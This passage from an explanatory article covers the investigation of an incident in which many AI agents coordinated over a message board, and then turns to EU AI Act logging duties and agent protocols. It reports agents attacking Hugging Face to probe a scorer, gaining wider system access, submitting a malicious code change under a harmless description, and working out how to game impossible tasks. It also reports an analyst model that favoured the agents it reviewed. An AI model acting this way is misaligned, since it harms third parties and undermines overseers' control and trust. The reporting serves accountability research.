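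Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then studied the agents' behaviour. They had a copy of the board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought. From these they worked out how many agents took part, the order of events and which agents gave work to which others.

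The agents had made this easier by inventing something close to a communication protocol. They signed their messages, addressed them to particular agents, and used conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. The researchers could therefore trace assignments back through several agents. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. The researchers also searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, which is close to measuring what Rasheed and colleagues call provenance coverage.

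For tracing errors, the most useful finding in the logs was a false claim that the scorer would examine the agents' methods. The agents had got this idea from a paper about the test, but as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but the agents held back because they expected the check. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. It does not say whether the attack would have happened without the false claim, and this can't now be tested. Still, retraction is meant to deal with cases like this, where hundreds of agents relied on a wrong premise and none withdrew it. The investigators had no recorded link to follow, so they had to find the premise in the agents'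 messages and reasoning.

### What the logs left open

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because of resets. Some agents had also communicated through other services. METR thinks agents probably didn't delete messages from the board, but it can't rule this out because the agents had gained wider access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped at once early on 12 July.

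Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, which raised a separate doubt about the findings. The model produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. It missed a large part of the data for one draft chart, and its analysis tended to favour whichever agent it was reviewing. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. METR found no case of the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript.

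The investigation did not cover how training had given rise to this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

Better logs might not have prevented the attack, since staff already knew about a message board on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Under its new procedure, staff on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is its own assessment, made after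 it already understood the incident.

### What European law requires

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act did not apply here. They cover high-risk systems on the market or in use, and the Act exempts research and testing before that stage. The rules also have not yet taken effect.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
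| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, such as a hospital | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping records. Six months may be too short for an investigator who looks into a mistake a year later, unless the system's purpose or health-records law requires a longer period.

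The duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so a system sold for calculating doses would probably fall under the later date. A general chatbot probably would not count as high-risk just because a clinician asked it for a dose, since the Act classifies systems by the purpose the provider intended.

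The Omnibus doesn't change the wording of the three provisions, but it allows two of them to be narrowed. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may then limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products covered by that law. These include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. The dosing system's supplier could therefore have lighter duties under the Act, while the hospital would still have to keep the logs it controls.

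### Events, not inferences

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* asks for events that help to identify risks and major changes to the system, to monitor it after sale, and to let deployers watch how it operates. It doesn't mention reasons. A log like this one would plausibly be enough for the dosing system:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Session starts |
| 09:03 | Input: laboratory report, weight 80 kg |
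| 09:03 | Output: 400 mg |
| 09:06 | Clinician approves |
| 14:20 | Input: weight 60 kg |

A reader can see that the weight came before the dose, but not that the dose was based on it or that the last line undermines the approval. The guide for engineers in aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets Article 12 this way and recommends an "inference log". Here "inference" has its machine-learning meaning, a single run of the model, so the log records runs and their details but not the steps in an argument.

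The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The logs don't have to include those people's reasons for accepting the match. Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons. It lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions request an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer can write that explanation afterwards, and the right covers stand-alone systems, not medical devices.

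*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It says the logs should also record transfers of authority, the points at which a person was supposed to check, corrections, and who owned the final decision. In the dosing case, the 14:20 entry would then appear as a correction, which would be an improvement. But this is the paper's own interpretation of the law, and the logs would still mostly record what happened in the exchange rather than which claims supported which.

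### Standards and agent protocols

Companies usually rely on technical standards to turn a general duty like Article 12 into a list of fields. Those standards are late, and the preamble to the Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. The Commission must now request standards that cover both the AI Act and the relevant product laws. Until the standards arrive, a supplier must largely decide for itself which events to log. Work at the IETF on a common format for agents' records is at an even earlier stage.

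Agents already share ways of exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a model access tools, documents and other context through a common interface. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents pass tasks to one another. The dosing model might use MCP to request the patient's weight from the hospital's database, and A2A to ask a pharmacy's agent to check for conflicts.

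A saved MCP exchange would be good evidence of where the weight came from, because it would show the request and the answer, 80 kg. It would not show that the model then used the figure. Mashayekhi points out that neither protocol defines what counts as a claim, evidence or an objection that still needs an answer. An agent can put reasons in a message's text, but the pharmacy's software would have no standard way to tell them from the rest. Mashayekhi's draft would add those definitions, but it leaves message delivery, signatures and permission to act to other protocols. A hospital would therefore need several layers from different sources, and no one has yet shown them working together.

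### Reasons to keep less

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping all this, because the burden lies in reading it. If each of METR's 1,300 transcripts had five million tokens at about four bytes each, the collection would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Privacy is a more serious concern. The links that make a dosing record traceable also reveal private information, because they connect a patient, an illness, a drug and a clinician. Mashayekhi warns that permanent identifiers can let someone connect a person's activity across separate sessions, and recommends sharing as little as possible and setting rules for deletion. A hospital could give the pharmacy only the claims it needs to check the dose and withhold the rest.

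Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold raw reasoning, which can reveal how they train their models and could help a competitor train a similar one. OpenAI let the outside researchers read unredacted transcripts, but to protect its intellectual property, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from chains of thought in the public report, compared with over 100 in the private version. The public report paraphrases others and omits some details of the main model's training. This compromise is workable because the people judging the evidence could read everything they were given without redactions, though outsiders have to trust their account.

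Records can also be used against those who keep them. If the log shows that a clinician dismissed a warning about the weight, a patient's lawyer will want it. OpenAI's investigation involved outside lawyers, assisted by experts including the security company CrowdStrike. In the United States, that arrangement can protect some findings from disclosure in court, though OpenAI does not give this as its reason. A legal minimum retention period, such as the EU's six months, is useful partly because it stops organisations from deleting inconvenient logs straight away.

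The same interests affect who gets to investigate. OpenAI set the dates the outside researchers could examine and could remove any non-public information. METR took no payment beyond free computing credit, and says that, apart from exceptions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader suggested that if companies will not agree to that, the law should require it for incidents above a set severity. With access required by law, investigators would no longer have to worry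 about being invited back.
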